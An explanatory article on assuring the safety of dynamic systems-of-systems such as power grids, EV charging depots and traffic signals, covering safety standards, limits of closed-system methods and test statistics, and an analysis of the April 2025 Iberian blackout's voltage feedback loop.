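# Assuring the safety of dynamic systems-of-systems with autonomous components

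## What is a dynamic system-of-systems, and what would it mean to assure its safety?

A system-of-systems is a set of systems that different organisations own, run and develop independently, and that together deliver something none delivers alone. Electricity grids and the Internet are common examples. Engineers call the members constituent systems. A system-of-systems is dynamic when its membership, connections or behaviour change while it operates. Assuring its safety means giving good reasons, backed by evidence, to believe it will not cause unacceptable harm. This is hard because the way its members affect one another can cause harm even when each works as its maker intended.

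In a hypothetical city at dusk in winter, solar output falls as people come home and switch on their ovens, so the price of electricity rises. A ride service keeps forty electric cars at a depot, and the company that runs the chargers delays charging until the price drops. The ride service has fewer charged cars at its busiest hour, so it raises its fares. Some customers drive themselves instead, the main road fills, and the adaptive traffic signals give that road longer green phases. The ride service's cars wait in the side streets and return to the depot with less charge than planned. At ten o'clock the price falls, and this depot and a hundred others start charging within the same minute. If the surge trips a local transformer, the signals on that street go dark, and the cars still out must cross the junctions without them.

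The scene is invented, but the links between its systems are ordinary. *Towards a Roadmap for Trustworthy Dynamic Systems-of-Systems* (Adler, Elberzhager and Siebert, 2022) noted that dynamic pricing in energy may affect dynamic pricing in mobility. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco brought driverless taxis to a stop.

The surge at ten o'clock matters beyond one street because an alternating-current grid stores very little energy. Generation must match load (everything that draws power) at every moment, and the grid's frequency, nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, shows whether it does. When load exceeds generation, the missing energy comes from the rotation of the generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls; a surplus speeds them up. Suppose the generators are rated at 30 gigawatts in total, and their rotation stores as much energy as they would produce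 in four seconds at that output. A sudden gap of 1.5 gigawatts then makes the frequency fall at first by about 0.3 hertz per second. Without any response, it would take just over three seconds to reach 49 hertz, where grids in continental Europe start to disconnect customers automatically. No control room can act that fast, so the response has to be automatic. Frequency is nearly the same across an interconnected grid, but voltage, which operators also watch, differs from place to place and needs local control.

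### Maier's characteristics

*Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in SEBoK, the systems-engineering profession's online reference work, lists five characteristics of a system-of-systems that it credits to the engineer Mark Maier. Operational independence means that the members would still do something useful if they were separated. The depot can charge cars for other customers, and the signals work without the ride service. Managerial independence means that the members' owners acquire and run them for their own ends. The charging company delays charging to save money, and its managers are not concerned with traffic. Evolutionary development means that the system-of-systems grows as members change, arrive and retire, and is never delivered as a finished whole.

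Geographical distribution is the simplest of the five, though definitions of it differ. *Looking back and forward* (Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo, 2024) takes it to mean that the members exchange only information. This definition suits the paper's example, a flock of drones that several city councils own and send out together to watch for floods, but it fits a power grid poorly. Members of a grid also exchange power, and a disturbance in the power flow reaches neighbouring members even if no one sends a message.

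Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole that comes from interactions between its members and that an engineer cannot identify by examining any member alone. A simple example is a traffic jam, which moves in the opposite direction to the cars in it and can outlast the lane closure that started it. Some emergent behaviour, such as smoother traffic across a city, is the reason for connecting the systems. Emergent behaviour that does harm is an emergent failure.

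Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, defines a system-of-systems by only two criteria, the operational and managerial independence of its components, and argues that distance and complexity are the wrong criteria. An air-defence network under one command is the same kind of engineering problem whether it fits on a single warship or covers hundreds of square miles. Cavalcante and colleagues require all five characteristics. Maier's test is more useful for safety, because when components are operated and managed independently, no single organisation can inspect the whole system and order a repair.

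Independence also has limits, which some descriptions overlook. When a large power station drops out without warning, the frequency changes for every other machine on the grid, and the others have to make up the difference within seconds. Yet *Analysis of the Smart Grid as a System of Systems* (2018), which applies the characteristics to the grid one by one, claims that elements can join or retire at any time without affecting the rest.

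### Four types of central authority

Systems-of-systems also differ in how much authority anyone holds over the whole. Maier described three types. Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) added a fourth, the acknowledged type, to describe American defence programmes that had central objectives and funding but whose members kept their own objectives and funding too. ISO/IEC/IEEE included all four types in its international standard *Systems and software engineering — Taxonomy of systems of systems* (2019).

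| Type | Authority over the whole | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager sets the purpose; members can run alone but normally serve that purpose | Most integrated air-defence networks |
| Acknowledged | A designated manager has objectives and resources; members keep their own owners, funding and development, and change by agreement | Smart charging under contract |
| Collaborative | Members agree on a purpose and take part more or less voluntarily; nobody can compel them | The Internet |
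| Virtual | There is no central manager and no agreed purpose | A national economy |

The charging example comes from *Iterative and Scenario-based Requirements Specification in a System of Systems Context* (2021). A driver's app plans a route and charging stops using data from systems owned by a car maker, a map provider, a charging operator and an energy provider. One team defines what the systems should do together and has contracts with all four owners, who still manage and fund their own systems.

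A smart grid, which uses data and automatic control to match supply and demand, is mostly of this acknowledged type. Its operator has the recognised task of keeping supply stable and some means to do so, but other companies own the solar plants, batteries and chargers. In an emergency, the operator may be able to order plants to change their output, and the grid then resembles a directed system. Thousands of home batteries that respond to a price, with no agreement among their owners, are closer to the virtual type.

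Shared mobility has weaker central control. Maier placed intelligent transport systems between collaborative and virtual, since no body in the United States then controlled their standards and the participants would often have conflicting purposes. In *Vision and Outlook on Systems-of-Systems in the High-Tech Equipment Industry*, Lukkien and Tretmans (2025) class vehicles that cooperate to avoid an accident as collaborative. They also treat independence as a matter of degree, which seems right, because a ride company that signs a charging contract gives up a little of its independence.

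According to SEBoK, most real systems-of-systems mix the types and shift between them over time, and many go unrecognised until something makes them important. The combination of grid, depot, ride service and signals in the winter scene is probably one of the unrecognised ones, and no one has the job of examining it because no one set it up.

What a safety argument can assume depends on the type of system-of-systems. Maier warned that people who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will think they have more control than they do, and that a member of a collaborative system is unlikely to act against its own interests. For example, a plan to prevent overloads by asking charging companies to forgo cheap power is reasonable if someone can order them to do so. Otherwise, the plan needs a contract, a payment or a law to back it up.

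### What "dynamic" adds

A German research project called DynaSoS tried to define how newer systems-of-systems differ from those Maier had described. The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern ran it with funding from the federal research ministry. Its researchers interviewed experts about possible uses in farming, manufacturing, mobility, healthcare, energy and cities. Adler, Elberzhager and colleagues report 97 interviewees from 83 organisations in *A Research Roadmap for Trustworthy Dynamic Systems of Systems*. The project's journal article, *Defining and Researching “Dynamic Systems of Systems”* (2024), gives 103 from the same 83, with the six extra people all in the cities and regions group. The researchers also searched the literature, kept 91 of the 160 documents they found, and extracted 241 research challenges, which they sorted into 58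 groups. They then held workshops, some with outside academics and engineers, to reduce these to the 24 challenges in the roadmap.

This is a broad survey of opinion, but it leans towards Germany, where 72 of the organisations were based. The institute recruited through its own network of partners, and only nine interviewees came from energy. The term "dynamic system-of-systems" had no definition when the project began. The roadmap's example systems were meant to be several years away, so the findings record what experienced people expect to be difficult rather than failures that have been studied.

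The project arrived at six characteristics. Four rework Maier's five under names that research communities already use, with operational and managerial independence merged into "heterogeneous open systems". The other two are dependence on large amounts of data and AI-based autonomy of the constituent systems. No single characteristic is called "dynamic", because several of them involve change. Members join and leave, and their makers update them, now often at short intervals. Software functions can move between computers during operation, and autonomous members adapt to the situation they detect.

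The journal article acknowledges that joining, leaving and continuous improvement occur in every system-of-systems, so dynamic ones differ from ordinary ones only in degree. *Systems of Twinned Systems* (Adesanya, Castro Silva and colleagues, 2025) adopts a distinction from earlier work between evolution, which is long-term change, and reconfiguration, which is change in real time. A utility that connects a new power station has years to study the effects, but the depot's load changes whenever a car plugs in, and an overnight software update can change the minute at which a hundred depots begin to charge.

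### Fixed rules and learned models

An autonomous component chooses actions without a human decision each time. The DynaSoS article focuses mainly on learned behaviour, and contrasts autonomous systems with ones that follow "a few comprehensible simple rules". For safety purposes, it is useful to count both kinds as autonomous. A protective relay that disconnects a solar plant when the voltage passes a set limit acts in a fraction of a second, with no human decision. Many important grid failures, including the Iberian blackout of April 2025, involve only fixed-rule devices like this.

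The two kinds call for different evidence. Anyone who has a relay's settings can work out what it will do at any voltage, but the combined effect of thousands of relays, whose settings are held by many different owners, remains unknown. With a learned model, such as the software that steers a driverless car, the behavior of the component itself is uncertain. The roadmap notes that even the designers often cannot explain beforehand how such a system will behave in a particular situation. Putting learned models into a grid or a road network therefore adds uncertainty about individual components to the existing uncertainty about how components interact.

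### Hazard, risk and the assurance case

In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions of its surroundings. Unlit traffic signals are a hazard because they may cause a fatal crash on a wet evening, even if they may hurt nobody on an empty street at three in the morning. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and a system is safe when no unacceptable risk remains. Safety is different from reliability, which Adesanya and colleagues define as continuity of correct service. A car that fails to leave the depot is unreliable, but it is safe while it stands there. A switch that cuts off an overloaded transformer every time is perfectly reliable, but it can still create a hazard by cutting power to traffic signals.

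Traditional definitions limit harm to injury and damage to property or the environment. In their roadmap, Adler and colleagues widen this definition so that any sufficiently severe loss counts as a safety matter. Under this definition, a long blackout is a safety failure even if nobody has traced a death to it.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated context. A very small one for the depot might run:

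- Claim: the depot will not overload the street's transformer while it charges up to forty cars.
- Argument: the transformer can carry 630 kilowatts, everything else on the street draws at most 200, and the depot's controller holds total charging below 400.
- Evidence: the transformer's rating, two years of meter readings from the street, and logs of tests in which the controller kept forty cars below 400 kilowatts.

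This case is sound when the engineers sign it. Then another company opens a smaller depot next door, which draws 100 kilowatts, and the possible total rises to 700. The first depot has not changed and its controller still passes every test, but the argument no longer supports the claim.

Claims about a whole grid are harder still. Adler, Elberzhager and Siebert (2022) distinguish engineering a smart grid to meet its sustainability objectives from assuring the absence of blackouts. A grid can have a bad hour and still meet a yearly target for its share of solar power, because other hours make up for it, but a claim that there will be no blackouts must hold for every hour, including those with combinations of faults that nobody has seen before. The two aims can also conflict. Dynamic systems save resources by using them more fully, and Adler and colleagues point out that this can leave too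 little in reserve to meet an unforeseen event or break a chain reaction. For example, if depots shift their charging on request, an operator can get through an ordinary evening with fewer power stations on standby, but then has fewer available if something unexpected happens.

The roadmap concludes that assurance cases in the form described by the ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 standard are "probably not feasible" for high-risk systems of this kind. Engineers can collect much of the evidence only once the system is running, and nobody has a good measure of an argument's strength, which a certification authority needs to decide whether the argument is strong enough. The roadmap also leaves open which parts of a case engineers must re-examine when the context changes. In the depot example, this is easy to answer because only one figure in the argument is out of date, but the charging company would first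 have to find out that it has a new neighbour.

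## Why do standard safety methods assume a closed system?

The engineers who signed the depot's assurance case broadly followed the procedure safety engineers have used for decades. They described a system, identified how it could cause harm, set limits, tested that it stayed within them and approved it. Two international standards set out this procedure in detail. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic systems that perform safety functions in any industry, and ISO 26262 adapts that standard to road vehicles.

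Standard safety methods assume a closed system, one whose boundary, context, design and responsible organisation are known and fixed before anyone approves it. *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (Trapp, 2015) traces this assumption to the principle, which it calls reasonable, that people can only certify what they completely know and understand. The assumption also has a historical reason, since most systems were closed and had little automation when committees wrote the standards (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024, *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*).

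### What each step takes for granted

The procedure starts by drawing a boundary around the system. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 on the concept phase, requires the system under assessment, which it calls the item, to be defined before anything else. Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, followed the standard for a delivery depot where a central computer steers driverless vans between loading docks, washing bays and charging points. Their item consists of the vans, the depot's sensors and computer, and the operators' screens and stop buttons, but not the street's electricity supply. This boundary is sensible for preventing collisions, but with the supply left out, no later step of the analysis could reveal a charging surge like the one in the winter scene.

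The analysts next list the hazards. Pandey and colleagues asked what would happen if each function failed completely, did more than intended, did less, or worked only intermittently. They found eight hazardous events, from loss of braking to a faulty prediction by the central computer, and all eight end with a van hitting a pedestrian. Analysts need to know the system's context to make such a list. According to Trapp, the standards require them to consider every operating mode of every collaborating system, which is impossible when those systems are unknown. For example, a solar plant will share its grid with batteries and heat pumps that households buy years after the plant is approved.

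An analyst who examines parts one by one can miss an interaction between them, even inside a single product. Trapp's example is an electric car with a separate motor for each rear wheel. An analyst who studies each motor alone is unlikely to notice that a difference in torque between them will turn the car.

ISO 26262 then assigns each hazardous event a level from A to D, based on the severity of the injury, the likelihood of being in the dangerous situation and the chance that someone can still avert the harm. Events below level A need only ordinary quality management. In the van depot, driving at up to 25 miles per hour among people on foot required level C for three of the six safety goals. With people fenced out and speeds below 10 miles per hour, one goal needed level A and the other five needed no level.

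These ratings are valid only while the system stays closed. They also depend on the item not affecting how often a situation occurs, but in a system-of-systems it can. An analyst working for the ride service might rate an unlit junction on a busy evening as very rare, because power cuts are rare. But if charging the service's cars helps to trip the transformer, the cars help to cause a situation that the analyst treated as a coincidence.

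The rating determines how reliable each safety function has to be. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 fewer than one in 100 million. Engineers divide the target among components, often with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

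This division is easiest when failures are independent. Suppose either of two relays can disconnect an overloaded depot, and each fails once in 1,000 attempts. If their failures are independent, both fail once in a million attempts. If one failure in twenty comes from a shared software fault, both fail about once in 20,000 attempts, or fifty times as often.

Safety engineers have long known about common-cause failures, and the IEC has added requirements on them to the third edition of its hardware rules. An engineer can check whether two relays within one product run the same code. But two competing makers of solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, may have bought code from the same supplier without either knowing.

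Engineers then build the system and verify it. The van depot shows why someone other than the designer should check the work. Its vans must stop if they receive nothing from the central computer for three seconds. Pandey and colleagues justify this limit by saying that a van at 15 miles per hour covers its 10-metre sensing range in that time, but it would cover 20 metres. The draft third edition of the general rules, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), introduces requirements on how independent the people who verify, validate and assess a system must be. These people check one version of the design, so their findings apply to a later version only if nothing relevant has changed.

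Approval requires someone who can take responsibility for the whole system. A safety manager collects the evidence into a safety case, and an assessor judges it. The IEC draft requires a safety strategy to consider all the safety-related systems in combination, not only single devices. This is workable in a chemical plant with one operator, but the grid, depot, ride service and signals have four separate managements, none of which has the right to see the others' designs.

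The same difficulty arises when a system changes. The standards require the organisation that modifies a system to analyse the effects and repeat any verification the change has undermined. This works if the organisation can see those effects. Adler and colleagues expect the members of a dynamic system-of-systems to evolve in ways that the others did not foresee, because different organisations develop them continuously. For example, a charging company that changes its start time may see no reason to tell the people who run the traffic signals.

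### Configurations and test hours

Testing an assembled system-of-systems in every possible configuration can take too long to be practical. Suppose it has twenty members, each running one of three software versions. It then has 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible configurations, and testing them all at one minute each would take about 6,600 years. If each member may also be disconnected, the number rises to 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion.

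These numbers overstate the difficulty somewhat, because many failures involve only two members. Twenty members form 190 pairs, each with nine combinations of versions, which makes 1,710 cases. Each test of the whole system covers 190 of these cases, one for each pair, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. This standard technique is well worth using, but it may miss a failure that needs three or more particular versions together. It also ignores settings, weather, prices and the order of events.

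The other calculation gives the testing time needed to support a claimed failure rate. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e<sup>−λT</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a tester needs a run without failures that would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the rate were λ or higher. Setting e<sup>−λT</sup> = 0.05 gives T = 3.0/λ. For one failure in a million hours, the limit for integrity level 2, the run must last about three million hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure, and 4.6 million hours for 99% confidence. If one failure occurs during testing, the 95% requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

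A fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night would collect three million hours (342 years) in 125 days, so the target is realistic for a large operator whose software stays the same. If the operator updates the software every 30 days and restarts the count each time, each version gets only 720,000 hours and the fleet never reaches the target. Even with no failures, 720,000 hours supports a claim of about four failures per million hours.

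Starting again at every update may be too strict, but the mathematics gives no simple rule for how much of the old record to keep. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of future inputs must be identical to the one in the records, not just similar. Their example is software with a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its critical job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. If that combination never occurred in the old setting but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will occasionally fail, despite a perfect record.

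A whole city or national grid poses a harder problem, because there is only one of each. A thousand cars can collect hours in parallel, but three million hours of experience with the whole city would take 342 years. Simulation helps with some of this. Reviewing their earlier work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test set-up could be trusted. For a system-of-systems, the set-up would have to include accurate models of other companies' systems.

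In practice, few approvals rest on test hours alone. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at level 4, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard's annex on the required hours is guidance, not binding. The IEC draft acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures, which come from design mistakes, cannot in general be quantified, but it allows developers to claim the target failure rate if they have met all its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of the standard still could not agree on what they can claim by following the recommended practices.

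### The case for restricting change

Closed methods nevertheless have a good record. Airliners have relied on software for critical functions for decades, and they crash far less often than pre-approval testing could have guaranteed. The usual aviation target is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. No one can test for a billion hours before the first flight, so the confidence has to come from careful design, review and a slow pace of change. It is hard to say how much each contributes, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry had collected little hard evidence on which practices work.

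Their earlier paper also gives a strong reason to leave working software alone. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing such a fault gains almost nothing, and the repair may introduce a new fault that causes errors every week. Littlewood and Strigini call the potential harm of a bad repair unbounded, and they say the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the software for a long time without failure. An operator who accepts fewer updates therefore takes on less of this risk and has more time to gain confidence in each version.

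Freezing a design leaves known security holes open, and an owner can freeze only what the owner controls. The first depot in the earlier example changed nothing, but its safety case failed because a neighbour moved in. Restricting change works better where someone controls admission. In the van depot, the central system must confirm that a new vehicle meets all the functional requirements before the vehicle may operate. A grid operator can set technical conditions for connecting a power station and delay the connection until studies are complete. Nobody has comparable authority over which cars enter a city or which tariffs their owners sign up to.

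### Approving the parts separately

If engineers cannot freeze the whole system, they might approve each member on its own and then check only how the members fit together. ISO 26262 provides a basis for this with the "safety element out of context", a component that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The supplier records its assumptions about the vehicle, and the vehicle's maker checks them. Trapp considers modular approval indispensable for open systems-of-systems but notes that the standard gives no concrete method for it.

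Modular approval works for properties where the limits on the parts add up to a limit on the whole, such as the load on the transformer on the depot's street. After the first depot's allowance and the street's other demand, the transformer has 30 kilowatts left for newcomers. If someone hands out allowances and every depot keeps to its own, the total stays within the rating, and no depot needs to know anything about the others' software.

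The same depots can still cause trouble at a larger scale. Suppose 3,750 of them, all on different streets, start charging at once because the price has just fallen. Each draws its permitted 400 kilowatts and no transformer overloads, but the load on the grid jumps by 1.5 gigawatts, enough to cause the rapid fall in frequency described earlier. Limiting how quickly each depot may increase its load would prevent this, but the engineers who approve the depots can learn that such a limit is necessary only by studying the grid as a whole. Safety contracts, which state what each system guarantees and what it assumes about others, make such limits easier to check once someone has identified them.

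When a system changes, engineers use impact analysis to trace which safety claims depend on the changed part, and reassess only those. Industry could hardly manage without this method. Trapp mentions engine control software with more than a thousand variants a year, each of which needs a safety assessment. In that case, one manufacturer holds the design documents and can trace every dependency. In a system-of-systems, a company can usually trace dependencies only within its own systems.

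Developers can be wrong about what their own software depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a team that assured its assessors that its software did not depend on GPS and had been designed to avoid it. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. If developers can miss a dependency in their own software, a neighbouring company has little chance of finding it in documents.

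Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, describe current practice in reusing old evidence as "all-or-nothing". They propose a method for giving that evidence partial weight when a vehicle moves from one setting to another, such as from winter to summer in the same city. The assessor states a few beliefs, including how confident they are that the new setting is no worse than the old. The method then calculates the lowest confidence in the vehicle's safety that fits those beliefs and the failure-free record.

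In their numerical example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter and wants to show fewer than one failure per 1,000 driving scenarios. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, confidence that the failure rate is this low is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this lower bound to about 89.9%, roughly as much as another 120 summer scenarios would. The older winter evidence therefore counts for about an eighth as much as summer evidence here, and adding more of it helps less and less.

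This is much better than discarding the record, but the argument depends heavily on the initial beliefs. The example also keeps the vehicle's software fixed, and the paper leaves updates to future work. The method would be difficult to apply to a city's traffic, because no assessor can be 90% confident that conditions are no worse without knowing what the other operators have changed.

### What newer standards relax

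Both main standards are under revision. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies. Voting on the general part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition extends to some classes of AI software and adds requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check whether it broke anything. For ISO 26262, the 2018 edition applies, and a twelve-week ballot on the draft of its part on supporting processes opened on 14 October 2026. According to ISO, that part covers development shared between companies and the integration of systems not developed under the standard. Both provisions are useful to a car maker with many suppliers, but they still assume a maker who puts the vehicle together.

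The existing rules also discourage systems from reconfiguring themselves. Trapp reads IEC 61508 as prohibiting dynamic reconfiguration, such as moving software to another computer when hardware fails. The 2010 edition only lists the technique as not recommended from safety integrity level 2 upwards, so a developer may still use it with a documented justification.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a design is inadequate for the situation, even though nothing has broken. ISO 26262 excludes these hazards because it deals with malfunctions, not nominal performance. A camera that works exactly as designed but misses a pedestrian against a low sun is therefore outside its scope. ISO 21448 also recognises that some dangerous situations are unknown at approval and requires manufacturers to look for them, including after release. This brings it closer to addressing emergent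 failure, in which every part may be working as specified. However, it still applies only to road vehicles, and it gives a vehicle's maker no means of changing an electricity tariff that leads a hundred depots to charge at once.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, relaxes the assumption of a fixed design and context. Developers must present a safety case, monitor whether its assumptions hold in service and revise it when they do not, but the standard prescribes no particular test. The German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61, for autonomous and cognitive systems, also leaves some of the safety work to be done during operation. Schneider and colleagues refer to it for safety supervisors, components that monitor a system's normal behaviour and judge the risk of what it might do next. Both documents allow for a product that encounters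 situations its designers did not list, but someone must still be responsible for the product and hold the evidence about it.

In 2019, ISO, IEC and IEEE jointly published three standards specifically for systems-of-systems. ISO/IEC/IEEE 21839 sets out what the developers of a single system should consider at each stage of its life if it may become part of a larger one. ISO/IEC/IEEE 21840 explains how to apply the general standard for engineering processes to a system-of-systems, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 21841 lists the four types of central authority. All three cover systems engineering in general and set no integrity targets. The companies behind the grid, the depot and the traffic signals could follow them all without anyone having to argue that the combination is safe.

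## What does the 2025 Iberian blackout show about emergent failure?

On 28 April 2025, a mild and sunny day, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 pm. More than 50 million people lost power, and parts of Spain had none for up to 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. At least eight deaths may be linked to the outage, from causes such as candle fires and generator fumes.

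ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. The panel published its final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, many interacting factors caused the collapse, and it was the first blackout in continental Europe in which generators disconnected one after another as the voltage rose. The account concerns conventional control and protection by fixed rules, not AI.

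### Voltage, reactive power and self-protection

Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions* compares voltage to the pressure in a network of water pipes. Spain's main lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV), but the actual voltage varies with place and time of day. Operators keep it within limits mainly by managing reactive power.

In an alternating-current grid, voltage and current reverse direction many times a second. The coils in motors and transformers take in energy during one part of each cycle and return it in another, and so does the electric field around a long power line. This back-and-forth flow is called reactive power and is measured in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). It delivers no net energy, but equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage.

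A long transmission line both supplies and absorbs reactive power. The amount it supplies depends on its voltage, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. If the current halves, the absorption falls to a quarter and the supply hardly changes, so a lightly loaded line supplies more than it absorbs and pushes the voltage up. Spain often has this problem. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025) explains that local solar power leaves the 400 kV network with very little to carry.

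Conventional power stations can absorb the surplus by continuously adjusting their reactive power. Shunt reactors, large coils connected to the grid, absorb a roughly fixed amount once someone switches them on. Solar and wind plants can also adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage if their controls are set to do so, but most plants in Spain were not set up this way.

Excessive voltage can break down insulation and destroy electronics, so owners fit relays that disconnect a plant when the voltage passes a set level, usually after a short delay. This disconnection, called a trip, puts the plant into a safe state, but the grid loses the power the plant was generating and any reactive power absorption it was providing.

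### From oscillations to collapse

Wind and solar output was normal for the season that morning. A conventional generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, replaced it overnight and then concluded from its security assessments that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

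The grid began to oscillate half an hour before the collapse. From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage on the peninsula swung back and forth about once every 1.6 seconds, which the panel traced to power converters in southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, large areas of the European grid swung against one another more slowly, about once every five seconds.

Spanish and French operators followed a common protocol by reconnecting lines to tie the grid together more tightly, reducing exports from Spain to France, and setting the direct-current link between the two countries to carry constant power. The oscillations died down, but the voltage rose. Each reconnected line supplied reactive power, and lower exports reduced the current, so the lines absorbed less reactive power. Operators had also switched off some reactors while the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. By 12:32 the voltages had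 settled within limits, below 420 kV.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine give this sequence for the last minute and a half:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants in Spain reduce output by about 500 MW, and small wind and solar units by another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, 727 MW |
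| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the system collapses |

The 500 MW reduction raised the voltage because these plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed was a constant fraction of their output. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates the effect for a power factor of 0.98. The fraction is then tan(arccos 0.98), or about 0.2, so the reduction removed about 100 MVAr of absorption while the voltage was already rising.

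The trip at Granada removed another 165 MVAr at once. Just before it, the voltage on the 400 kV side of the transformer was 417.9 kV, which would have been acceptable anywhere in Europe, so anyone watching those readings would have seen nothing wrong. But the relay measured the 220 kV side, where the transformer's ratio was fixed at a setting that made the voltage higher relative to nominal than on the 400 kV side. The relay was set to act without delay at 10% above nominal.

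Nineteen seconds later the plants near Badajoz tripped, with last recorded voltages between about 430 and 434 kV. The plants in the other provinces followed almost immediately. Within 21 seconds the three events had removed 2,010 MW of generation.

Generators on a connected grid turn in step. When a region suddenly loses generation, power flows in from its neighbours and the region's remaining generators fall behind in their rotation. Beyond a certain lag, the connecting lines can no longer pull them back into step, and relays disconnect the lines to prevent damage. In the 2025 blackout, this separated Spain and Portugal from the neighbouring grid, leaving them with too little generation and a falling frequency.

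### The feedback loop

Each plant that tripped to protect itself from high voltage raised the voltage for the plants that remained. This feedback was strong because so much of the reactive power was being absorbed by plants that could trip. According to figures from the panel's report that Albustami and Taha cite, just before the final rise, renewable plants at fixed power factor in the south of Spain were absorbing 2,300 MVAr, the connected reactors 1,300, and the conventional power stations only 74. More than 60% of this absorption would therefore be lost if the renewable plants disconnected.

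Albustami and Taha tested the mechanism in a computer model of a 2,000-node grid, set to a state resembling Spain's. When 26 renewable plants gradually reduced their output, the first one tripped after 15 seconds, and the region separated from the rest of the grid 4.1 seconds later. They then repeated the run with one change at a time. When the plants adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, none of them tripped. In a run where tripped plants' absorption of reactive power stayed in place, six plants tripped before the separation instead of sixteen, and the region stayed connected for 40 seconds after the first trip.

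These runs are good evidence for the loop, although the model's voltage rises more slowly than Spain's did and the model then loses generation faster. The panel's static models also fall short, reproducing only 3 to 4 kV of the 16 to 17 kV rise at Granada, which took about a minute. The mechanism is clearer than exactly how much each cause contributed.

Small solar installations probably caused some of the voltage rise. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed rooftop units tripping as the transmission voltage went up. Their owners then drew more power from the grid. This changed the flows and reduced the load on some transmission lines, and the voltage rose further. Neither Red Eléctrica nor the local distribution companies could see or control most units below 1 MW.

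The panel concluded that manual control was too slow to interrupt the loop in the last 38 seconds. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators had to decide on and switch each remaining reactor manually. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) assumes that a manually switched reactor takes 30 seconds to act, a solar plant's own controls take 100 milliseconds, and the fastest electronic compensators take 20 milliseconds. In one of the paper's simulations, a sudden loss of load made ten plants trip. When plants quickly absorbed an extra 48 MVAr, the first relay reset 28 milliseconds before its timer ran out, and no plant tripped.

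Automatic load shedding acted in time, but it was the wrong remedy. It disconnects pumps and customers when the frequency falls, which helps when the grid is short of generation, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. In Albustami and Taha's main run, load shedding raised the voltage at the plants to 31% above nominal, and all the remaining renewable plants tripped. The panel found that the real schemes in Spain and Portugal had worked as designed. Its simulations also indicated that more inertia, the energy stored in rotating machines, would not have prevented the loss of synchronism.

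### What complied with the rules

The rules allowed much of what contributed to the blackout. Spain let its 400 kV network reach 435 kV on occasion, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. The operator could therefore run the grid at the voltage above which some plants could disconnect, and only 5 kV below the threshold for the others.

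Fixed power factor was also the rule for renewable plants, and reactors were normally switched manually. The operators followed the agreed protocol in responding to the oscillations.

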